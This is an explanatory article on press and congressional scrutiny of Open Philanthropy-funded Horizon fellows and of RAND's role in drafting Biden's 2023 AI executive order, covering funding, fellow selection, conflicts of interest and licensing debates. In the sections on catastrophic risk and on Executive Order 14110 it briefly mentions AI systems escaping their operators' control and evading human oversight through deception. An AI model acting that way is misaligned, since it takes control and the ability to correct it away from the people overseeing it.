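# Press and congressional scrutiny of Open Philanthropy-funded fellows and of RAND's part in the 2023 US executive order on AI

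## The organizations, the executive order and the sequence of events

In late 2023 the news outlet Politico published two investigations by reporter Brendan Bordelon into the private money behind AI policy in Washington. On 13 October he reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. On 15 December he reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that also received Open Philanthropy grants, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. In both stories he presented proposals to make AI safer as the project of a billionaire's network. Members of Congress later based inquiries on the reporting, and the organizations involved have disputed much of what it implied.

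### Open Philanthropy and its money

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, later, the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between that foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff studied causes, found grantees and recommended grants, many of which Good Ventures funded. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". A reporter who traced an Open Philanthropy grant from 2022 or 2023 to the couple was therefore usually right.

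Other donors have since contributed, and they supplied more than $100 million of the funding that the organization directed in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the couple has given more than $4 billion through it to causes including global health, animals, AI safety and the effective altruism community.

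Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Much of its giving goes to cheap health measures in poor countries. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. The reasoning follows from the criteria Open Philanthropy applied to causes in general, which were importance, neglect by others, and whether money could help. A disaster that could kill most people ranks high on importance even at a low probability, and for years few other funders supported work on this risk. A sceptic can reply that the probability is a guess, or that other funders stayed away because they thought the problem unreal. A person's views on AI can't be inferred from whether they are an effective altruist, since many effective altruists work on malaria and many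 people who fear an AI catastrophe have no tie to the movement.

### Horizon and RAND

The October story centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting job candidates at CSET who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and finding it risky to hire them. He wanted a programme to send such people to.

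Horizon fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy work is done, then talk to offices that want technical help. If an office and a fellow choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. The fellow and the host office agree on the work, and Zwetsloot's examples ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to studying biotechnology research in Russia. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship before Horizon became a separate charity, then gave it launch grants. Other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The programme was still recruiting in July 2026 for placements in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*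 (2026), and had added a senior level for people who typically have twelve or more years of experience.

RAND, one of the think tanks that hosted Horizon fellows, is a nonpartisan nonprofit, much older and larger than Horizon, that conducts research for government and other clients. Jason Matheny became its president and chief executive in July 2022, and RAND (2026) still listed him in that role in April 2026. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he came from the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. Before that he was founding director of CSET, and earlier he directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists three titles he held under Biden at the National Security Council and the White House science office. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) lists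 preventing technological disaster among the few priorities he brought to his new job.

Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher often named in the dispute over the order, had also worked in the Biden White House. He is the founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists posts at the National Security Council and the science office, and an earlier job managing research programmes at IARPA.

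Officials who wanted help with an AI order had reason to call Matheny or Alstott as former colleagues, regardless of who funded RAND. But the ties to Open Philanthropy also predate Matheny's time at RAND. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the grantmaker had been the main funder of CSET. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to two more connections: a seat on Horizon's board and membership of the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. For the trust membership, Cruz cited an announcement from a year earlier.

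### Catastrophic risk, present harms and licensing

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that in 2023 some people wanted AI to move faster, while others worried about its risks and wanted regulation. He said the second group disagreed about which risks should come first.

People who prioritized catastrophic risk were concerned about future systems, more capable than any then on the market, that might help a novice make a biological weapon or escape their operators' control. Those focused on present harms pointed to damage from products already in use, such as biased hiring tools, loss of privacy and the use of copyrighted work without permission. A person can care about both, and the dispute was largely over the attention of Congress. In the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) quoted Bordelon's summary of critics' fear that a focus on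 long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules" on technology companies. This fear depends on the assumption that legislators can deal with only one kind of AI law at a time, which is plausible but hard to test.

The disagreement sharpened over licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. Licensing appeals to people who fear a catastrophe because a fine or lawsuit would come too late if a model did irreversible damage. For people concerned with present harms, a licence for next year's largest model does nothing to help a tenant whom a screening program has already rejected.

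Regulation might even make things worse, because big companies can afford the tests and the lawyers, while small ones may not be able to. A regulator that relies on the leading firms for its expertise may also come to serve them, a problem known as "regulatory capture". When technology chief executives told senators in the autumn of 2023 that they supported regulation, critics doubted them, Lazzaro noted.

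The main licensing proposal in Congress came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). According to the text from Blumenthal's office, developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need licences from an independent oversight body. The licences would require them to manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, and legal liability for companies whose systems breached privacy or violated civil rights.

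The framework covers present harms involving facial recognition, deepfakes and civil rights, as well as licences for the largest models, so its text does not show one concern displacing the other. The framework entered the October story because a fellow with Open Philanthropy funding worked in Blumenthal's office. It was a blueprint for laws and had no legal force. Two years later the same senators introduced a bill for testing advanced systems, which Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes.

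### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It draws on powers granted by the Constitution or existing statutes, and a later president can cancel it. Most of this order concerned the government's own conduct, and AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

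Biden set out eight principles in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The first was safety and security, but workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy each had a principle too. He described discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare as something that had already happened. A good deal of the order is about issues other than catastrophic risk.

The provisions at issue in the RAND story are in section 4, on the safety and security of AI. Several of them turn on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, useful in many settings, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or which someone could easily modify to do so. The definition comes with three examples of such tasks:

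- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Loss of control through deception is a central concern of people who worry about catastrophic risk, and its inclusion in the executive order is one reason people took an interest in who wrote it.

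Companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well, and numerical thresholds determined who was covered. The order created no licence, so a company that had filed its report could carry on without waiting for approval. Even Cruz, who called the order an "audacious plan for the government to control AI development" in a hostile letter, described the duty as submitting records and safety evaluations.

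Cruz complained that these duties would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Opponents of licensing make the same argument about regulatory capture, but these duties were lighter than licensing. The critics in the October story had feared that Congress would do too little to restrain technology firms. Cruz drew on the same reporter's work to argue that the administration was doing too much.

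### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce their licensing framework |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott testifies on AI and national security before a Senate subcommittee |
| 13 October 2023 | Politico publishes the story on fellows |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 17 to 22 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days |
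| 14 December 2023 | Leaders of the House Science Committee write to the federal standards agency, NIST, about AI safety research |
| 15 December 2023 | Politico publishes the story on RAND and the order |
| 1 July and 13 September 2024 | Cruz writes to the National Science Foundation and to RAND |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

Bordelon's story about the fellows came out in October, five weeks before the crisis at OpenAI, so the crisis did not prompt reporters to begin looking into effective altruism's reach in Washington. It did bring the movement to wide public notice, because people connected with effective altruism sat on the board that dismissed Altman. That attention may have affected how people later read the October story and how they received the one in December. One of those board members, Tasha McCauley, also held an adjunct post at RAND, as Cruz later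 pointed out.

Six members, three from each party, signed the House letter on 14 December, which was about the quality of the research that NIST might fund. The RAND story appeared the next day, so the letter cannot have been a reaction to the published story. The letter is easy to misdate because the press release from Representative Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), is dated 15 December. Cruz dated the RAND story 16 December, although the web address he gave for it contains the 15th.

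Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Its opening paragraphs discuss diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the economy, but give no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The text contains no evidence that the Politico stories led to the revocation.

### Four separate questions

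Much of the argument since 2023 has run together four questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Who paid? Grant records and tax filings bear on this directly, and it is the easiest of the four to settle.

Establishing who wrote a given sentence of the executive order requires drafts, correspondence or accounts from people who took part. A grant to an institute does not show that anyone there wrote it.

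Instructions to staff, conditions attached to a grant or a practice of clearing text with the funder would show that the funder directed the work. Even if none of these were found, the money could still have made a difference, because a funder can also get much of what it wants by choosing people who already agree with it.

Whether the policy was good depends on what the government would have learned from the companies' reports, how much the reporting would have burdened them, and how serious the risks were. Any outside ties the order's drafters had would not change the answer.

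## The news report on Horizon fellows and the replies to it

Politico headlined Bordelon's October story *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The outlets that retold it added their own strong opinions. Lazzaro used it in her Fortune newsletter to illustrate how exposed government is to special interests. Naked Capitalism quoted it at length in a blog post, *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), and complained that Bordelon had spent too long on who was connected to whom and too little on why technology investors would want regulation. TYT (2023), a progressive broadcaster, discussed it on the day it appeared. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, presented it as a story about left-wing money. Their accounts of what Bordelon found agree, apart from one mistake in the numbers.

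### What the story reported

According to Lazzaro, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. TYT's caption wrongly placed a dozen of them in "key congressional offices". Open Philanthropy's published grant record for the 2022 cohort lists fifteen fellows and their hosts. Only two worked in Congress, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Three worked in federal agencies, and the other ten worked at think tanks and similar nonprofits, including Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Some of the fifteen worked on pandemics, not AI.

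A second cohort had started by October 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the chamber's effort to regulate AI with help from three senators, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject, as did Richard Blumenthal. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at RAND and CSET.

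He wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. In the passage that Naked Capitalism reproduced, he supported this with a line about "drafting legislation" from an Open Philanthropy web page and photographs showing at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. This evidence shows that fellows were well placed to shape a bill, but does not establish that any of them did so.

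The fellow in Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI immediately beforehand. Horizon disclosed this on its website, where the Daily Caller News Foundation found it. The 2022 list has nobody in Blumenthal's office, so the fellow probably arrived in 2023, some weeks or months before Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their licensing framework on 8 September. Nobody quoted in these accounts claimed that the fellow drafted any of the framework.

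The Chronicle of Philanthropy later asked Zwetsloot whether fellows who came straight from big AI companies gave those companies undue influence. He answered that former employees do not necessarily support their old firm, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. Zwetsloot himself had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months after his doctorate. His answer is reasonable about attitudes, but it doesn't address money. A person can dislike a former employer and still own shares in it, so a fellow's financial disclosures would be more informative than their opinions.

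### Financial conflict of interest

Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. According to TYT, he told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organization funding them has specific policy interests, and that they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. The Washington Examiner's late 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". He called that a conflict of interest.

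Stretton objected to two different things, a policy interest and a chance to make money. Almost any foundation that pays for fellows has a policy interest. When Open Philanthropy announced its programme in 2021, it named as models the fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), TechCongress, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, whose fellows work on health policy. A health foundation has views on health law, so Stretton's rule would keep its fellows away from the subject they came to work on. On this point, he was objecting to a common Washington practice that Horizon also follows.

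The question of money is more specific to this case. Bordelon described links between Moskovitz and two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the passage in Naked Capitalism, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. These links show that the people knew and helped one another, but they are weak evidence that Moskovitz would profit from AI law. A grant gives the donor no share of later profits, and the Asana deal gave Altman's side a stake in Moskovitz's business. An ownership stake in an AI developer would matter far more, because a law that kept out competitors could raise the stake's value.

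Asked about the conflict, Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". If true, this answers the complaint about policy interests but not the financial one. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, addressed the financial complaint in a written answer, which readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion board, quoted in a thread titled *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would impose special costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would benefit because they build less dangerous systems, which the rules would not cover.

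Two academics whom Bordelon quoted thought the opposite. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy could help bring in licensing and so lock in the lead of a few companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

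Both sides can be right about different firms. If a licence were required only above some very large scale of training, it would not affect companies that make small models, as Levine said. But it would affect the firms the critics had in mind, those trying to challenge OpenAI with a large model and less money for compliance. Levine's defence also depends on the rule being narrow. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework would also have required licences for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and small firms sell those products.

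Readers in the Forum thread disagreed about how serious the charge was. One believed that Open Philanthropy had tried hard not to steer fellows for its staff's own benefit, but still thought it "very reasonable" to raise investments, board seats and a marriage as conflicts of interest. This reader guessed, with 70% confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier than companies' and foundations' usual dealings with Congress, and asked for evidence either way.

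That evidence would have to include the stakes Moskovitz and his foundations held in AI companies in 2023 and the bills each fellow handled. A large stake would create a conflict only for fellows whose work could affect its value, not for a fellow who spent the year on vaccine supply.

### Selection by belief

TYT, crediting the story, said the arrangement was as if AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had a nonprofit arm that paid for Middle East policy fellows in congressional offices. The comparison works best if the fellows share their funder's outlook. But according to TYT's summary, Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows held diverse views on AI's existential dangers.

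The first recruiting documents are hard to reconcile with that denial. In its 2021 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy said that, besides suitable seniority, it would mainly look for three qualities in applicants. It listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first, followed by aptitude for policy work and some relevant expertise. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and it is a common reason for prioritising catastrophic risk from AI. Open Philanthropy also said the programme aimed to enlarge the community of people working where US policy overlapped with its own longtermist programmes.

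Applicants had to explain in writing how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals on the societal effects of technology, according to essay questions the Technology Policy Fellowship team posted on the Forum. When someone asked how the programme differed from TechCongress and AAAS, the team answered that it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

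One can defend this as a test of interest rather than belief. On its own website, Open Philanthropy more mildly invited people with an interest in, or expertise relevant to, the long-term societal impacts of AI and biotechnology. Someone might have that interest and still think predictions of extinction are nonsense. The selectors also planned to weigh personality and communication skills more heavily than knowledge, and they wanted people who could work with those they disagreed with. Still, "alignment" with a funder's "longtermist interests and priorities" is hard to read as just interest in the subject, and applicants who had seen the announcement would have known what answer the selectors wanted.

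Zwetsloot may have accurately described how Horizon was choosing people when he spoke in October 2023. Horizon was by then a separate organization, and the alignment criterion came from a 2021 announcement. But the first cohort, chosen after that announcement, included the fellow in Heinrich's office, and the people who started in 2023 had also answered a call that went out in Open Philanthropy's name. Zwetsloot did not mention in his reply that the programme had once asked for alignment.

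Some evidence suggests that fellows differ in their views. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and on limits to chip exports, and that some are sceptical. The newspaper added that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. It also counted nine fellows placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. The party split is evidence against a partisan network, but it doesn't answer the charge about fellows' beliefs, since people in both parties worry about catastrophic risk.

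The scoring guide for each cohort would do much to settle this, particularly alongside the essays of accepted and rejected applicants. An anonymous survey could also help if Horizon fellows and fellows from TechCongress, which recruits for similar jobs, answered the same questions about AI risk.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

Bordelon reported that many AI thinkers regarded threats to human survival as science fiction, far removed from the harms that Washington should address. Venkatasubramanian complained of a push to make long-term risk everyone's only concern, and asked how likely such outcomes were and what the claims about them were based on. According to Naked Capitalism's summary, the story ended with groups such as Public Citizen and the Algorithmic Justice League trying to draw attention to civil liberties against a richer and better organized opponent.

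Some readers in the Forum thread found this unfair, because effective altruists had written at length on the questions Venkatasubramanian asked. Another reader replied that they had written for people who already accepted the premises, and that a movement that prides itself on using evidence had produced little to justify its spending on AI safety.

When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked whether Open Philanthropy's position biased fellows against short-term needs, Zwetsloot said that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning, and that fellows and host organizations set their own agenda. One of his examples of fellows' work, auditing AI tools for equity, addresses a present harm. Another fellow had helped to run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. He chose these examples himself, so they show that fellows could work on short-term needs but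 not how many did.

Open Philanthropy stated its purpose openly in the 2021 call. It wrote that managing the long-term societal impacts of AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities, and that it wanted to help people interested in its priority areas gain experience of US policy. It meant to add people on one side of the argument about what matters most. It is less clear whether this took anything from the other side. A fellow paid by someone else adds staff time, so an office can do more work on catastrophic risk without doing less on hiring bias. But the fellow doesn't add to the senator's own time or to the time on a committee's calendar.

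A researcher could compare bills and hearings in offices before and after a fellow arrived, but offices already interested in AI are the ones that ask for fellows. It would be fairer to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that made an offer to one but lost out to another office. There should be many such offices. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows the year before.

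### Who decides at each stage

According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Levine told Politico that his organization had taken no "active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said Horizon had started the fellowship as consultants to the grantmaker, until it could launch its own legal entity and pay salaries directly. His account of each stage can be checked against the 2021 documents.

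Applicants sent in a CV, two personal statements and an essay of up to 500 words on one policy idea for the US government to pursue. Open Philanthropy wrote in the call for applications that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications", which sounds as if it did its own screening. Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Forum that August, described the fellowship as "run by Open Philanthropy". Luke Muehlhauser was the fellowship's programme officer, and a separate project team was helping. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he ran the project independently. These accounts are compatible if the project team read the applications and held the interviews while Muehlhauser set the aims. Levine's denial would then be fair about who did the work, but the selection criteria went out under his employer's name. Messages about the final list would show whether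 Muehlhauser approved or rejected anyone.

Fellows bound for think tanks and the executive branch then trained for eight weeks, with about seven hours of remote classes a week, plus a weekend in Washington. They practised writing and analysis, learned how government institutions work, and looked for suitable hosts. Congressional fellows trained full time in Washington for three weeks with an outside partner that had prepared dozens of people for such posts. The organizers controlled the curriculum at this stage. The topics they advertised were practical, but they don't show what the guest speakers recommended.

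At the matching stage, fellows and their hosts made most of the choice. Trainees had two months to find a placement, or three weeks in the congressional track, and anyone who failed had to leave the programme. No office had to accept anybody. The organizers suggested offices, introduced trainees to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. Such help can steer trainees a good deal without compelling them, especially those with several offers. The cluster of fellows around Schumer's group might therefore reflect what the senators wanted, where ambitious fellows hoped to work, or what the organizers advised. Records of who introduced whom would help to distinguish these explanations.

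Once placed, fellows worked full time for their hosts. Open Philanthropy expected those in Congress to research policy, educate members and colleagues, draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. Bordelon quoted the page accurately. These duties are ordinary for a congressional aide, and they include both activities that Stretton wanted to rule out for fellows whose backers might gain.

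Levine's statement is weakest on renewals. A second term required the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant, while others received their pay through a think tank or partner organization. A fellow who hoped for another year therefore had a reason to keep Open Philanthropy satisfied. The accounts of the story contain no example of Open Philanthropy refusing a renewal because of a fellow's policy work, and the arrangement dates from before Horizon could pay fellows itself.

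### Horizon's promises of independence

In his Chronicle interview, published on 30 November 2023, Zwetsloot described a different structure, in which Open Philanthropy would be one funder among several. He said Horizon took no policy positions and did not pass any on to fellows. He also said it had a written fundraising policy under which it worked independently of its donors, and that it would refuse money from a prospective donor who seemed to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

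This policy would cover a company that offered money in return for help with a bill, but probably not the donor that critics were worried about. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted more people with its priorities to build careers in and around government, which a donor can want without naming a law. In the question session, it explained that much of a fellowship's value came from moving people into careers that included time in the US government. Horizon could fully keep Zwetsloot's promise about donors who want particular decisions without answering the critics' complaint, which was about a donor who helps to choose the people who will later advise on many decisions.

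Later reporting on export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China, raises the same difficulty. Many effective altruists support these controls. The Washington Examiner found that, according to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls and another at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had researched them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that the host organization entirely drives a fellow's work.

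Many national security conservatives want the same controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks may well have introduced the bill without any fellow. The bureau administers export controls, so someone who works there will naturally study them. In these cases, fellows worked on policies that many effective altruists favour, at the direction of hosts who had their own reasons to pursue them. Separating the host's influence from the funder's would require a case where the two disagreed.

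### Recruitment, pay and placement in 2026

Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme, according to a note on the old page for its *Technology Policy Fellowship*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs it and recruits widely. University career offices, including those at Binghamton and Rutgers, advertised the places that begin in 2027, with a deadline of 30 August 2026. For the previous cohort, Horizon also posted a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Advertising there brings in more applicants who already share the movement's concerns, though it does not amount to screening by belief.

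Horizon now selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. In the notice that Binghamton circulated, Horizon asks for expertise in a technology and a wish to serve the public, and does not mention longtermism or a funder's priorities. That is a real change from 2021, but it does not prove how Horizon scores applications, because an organization need not publish every criterion it uses.

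Horizon planned to make most fellowship offers by the end of November 2026. Part-time training is scheduled for January to March 2027 and matching with hosts for April to May, with most fellows starting in the summer. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, not to congressional offices. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and most receive more than one placement offer. The host then supervises and directs all of the fellow's work. A second term is still possible.

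Base pay has risen since Zwetsloot's interview:

| Cohort or year | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | no such level |
| Starting summer 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | no such level |
| Starting summer 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

Fellows in the newest cohort also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. In 2023 Zwetsloot said that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The standard rate has risen by almost a quarter since then. The increase does not seem to have attracted people who leave policy work, since Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles.

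The charity evaluator Founders Pledge reached a similar view of the programme's results. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the organization to donors, based on interviews with fellows and others in Washington policy. At the time of writing, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and all who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It supports Horizon because government is short of expertise, with fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs going to work there. For someone who shares Stretton's worry, this high retention makes the matter more serious, because the people a donor helped to bring in remain after the donor stops paying.

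Horizon has added other routes into the same work. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. It also has a part-time Career Accelerator, which the La Follette School advertised in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The accelerator is for people moving into AI policy from other careers, and for students and professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research.

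Zwetsloot conceded in 2023 that fellowships were not a lasting solution and that government needed permanent staff with such expertise. Congress has been slow to hire them. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, Irwin (2026) reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most aides who handle AI also cover several other subjects and usually get their technical knowledge from committee staff. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI specialist to start in the next Congress, apparently the first on a member's personal staff.

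## The news report on RAND's part in the order and RAND's replies

On 15 December 2023, Bordelon reported that people at RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. The story, headlined *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, followed his first one, about fellows in offices that were working on AI bills.

Senator Ted Cruz summarized Politico's story in a September 2024 letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Cruz footnoted his claims, but he was attacking the order and made some errors. For example, he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was a separate grantmaker with its own donors. The letter is good evidence of what Politico printed but is less reliable about what happened at the White House.

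### The claim about written drafts

According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting requirements for the most capable models. The scientist was Jeff Alstott, whose title Liberty Nation, a conservative website, gave in its account of the story.

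Cruz's sentence has only the word "substantial" in quotation marks, so "written drafts" may be his paraphrase of something vaguer. Substantial help could mean long phone calls about how to measure computing power, which would leave no draft to compare with the finished order.

Other outlets made stronger claims. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described extensive consulting that included "drafting the final documents". CryptoRank's *RAND's Role in Shaping Biden's AI Policy Raises Questions About Influence*, a repost of a Cryptopolitan article, said RAND "significantly drafted" the order. Neither outlet offered its own evidence or quoted anyone from RAND or the White House saying that RAND wrote the final text. The retellings also differ on how closely the reporting requirements matched Open Philanthropy's policy priorities. CryptoRank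 wrote that the requirements "resemble" those priorities, while Liberty Nation wrote that they reportedly "nearly duplicate" the funder's "privacy priorities", probably a slip for "policy priorities".

Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and two Horizon fellows worked there. But even a close match would not show that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to write. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the reporter noted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), an article about Matheny's hiring at the White House.

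An AI researcher whom Bordelon did not name told Politico, as quoted by Liberty Nation, that RAND had served as "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it could simply have helped officials draft and carry out their own priorities. The researcher said RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation".

An anonymous source can help establish a fact if the reporter checks the claim against a document or a second witness. "Influence operation" is an opinion that anyone who had heard about RAND's work could have held. Liberty Nation did not say whether the researcher had seen any drafts or had a stake in the argument over the order. The remark's factual claim, that RAND proposed some provisions first, is more useful, and RAND's own spokesperson came close to confirming it.

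### The staff meeting

At least one RAND employee had asked about the money before the story appeared. According to CryptoRank, the employee worried at an all-hands meeting in October 2023 that the connection with Open Philanthropy might undermine RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity. CryptoRank also described a fear that RAND would put an "effective altruism agenda" ahead of impartial work. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* mentioned similar accusations inside RAND, but may have relied on Politico.

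RAND had nearly 2,000 employees at about that time, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, and one person's question does not show how many of them were uneasy. The employee may also have been reacting to Politico's first story, in which Bordelon named RAND as one of the places where fellows worked. Still, the worry was not confined to opponents of the order. At least one RAND employee thought its reputation for objectivity, which its researchers depend on, was at risk.

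Cruz wrote that days before Biden signed the order on 30 October, Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Cruz did not name the occasion, but it seems to have been the all-hands meeting, which fits the date.

A recording of the meeting would be better evidence than anyone's memory of it, because it would establish exactly what Matheny and the employee said. It would also show that Matheny knew about RAND's work on the order before the public saw the text. But a chief executive talking to his own staff has some reason to make their work sound important, so a researcher would need the drafts to determine how much of RAND's wording remained in the final order.

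### What RAND accepted and what it disputed

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, acknowledged in 2023 that RAND staff had played a role in drafting the order, according to CryptoRank. He presented this as RAND's ordinary work of studying important topics and then sharing its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers", as DailyAI quoted him. His admission carries more weight than a denial would, because a spokesperson's job is to protect the institution.

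RAND disputed how much its staff had contributed. Cruz, citing the same Politico story, complained that a RAND spokesperson had tried to minimize the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. This defence was awkward because the unnamed researcher had objected that RAND was the first to recommend key provisions. The two descriptions differ mainly in the words "some" and "key".

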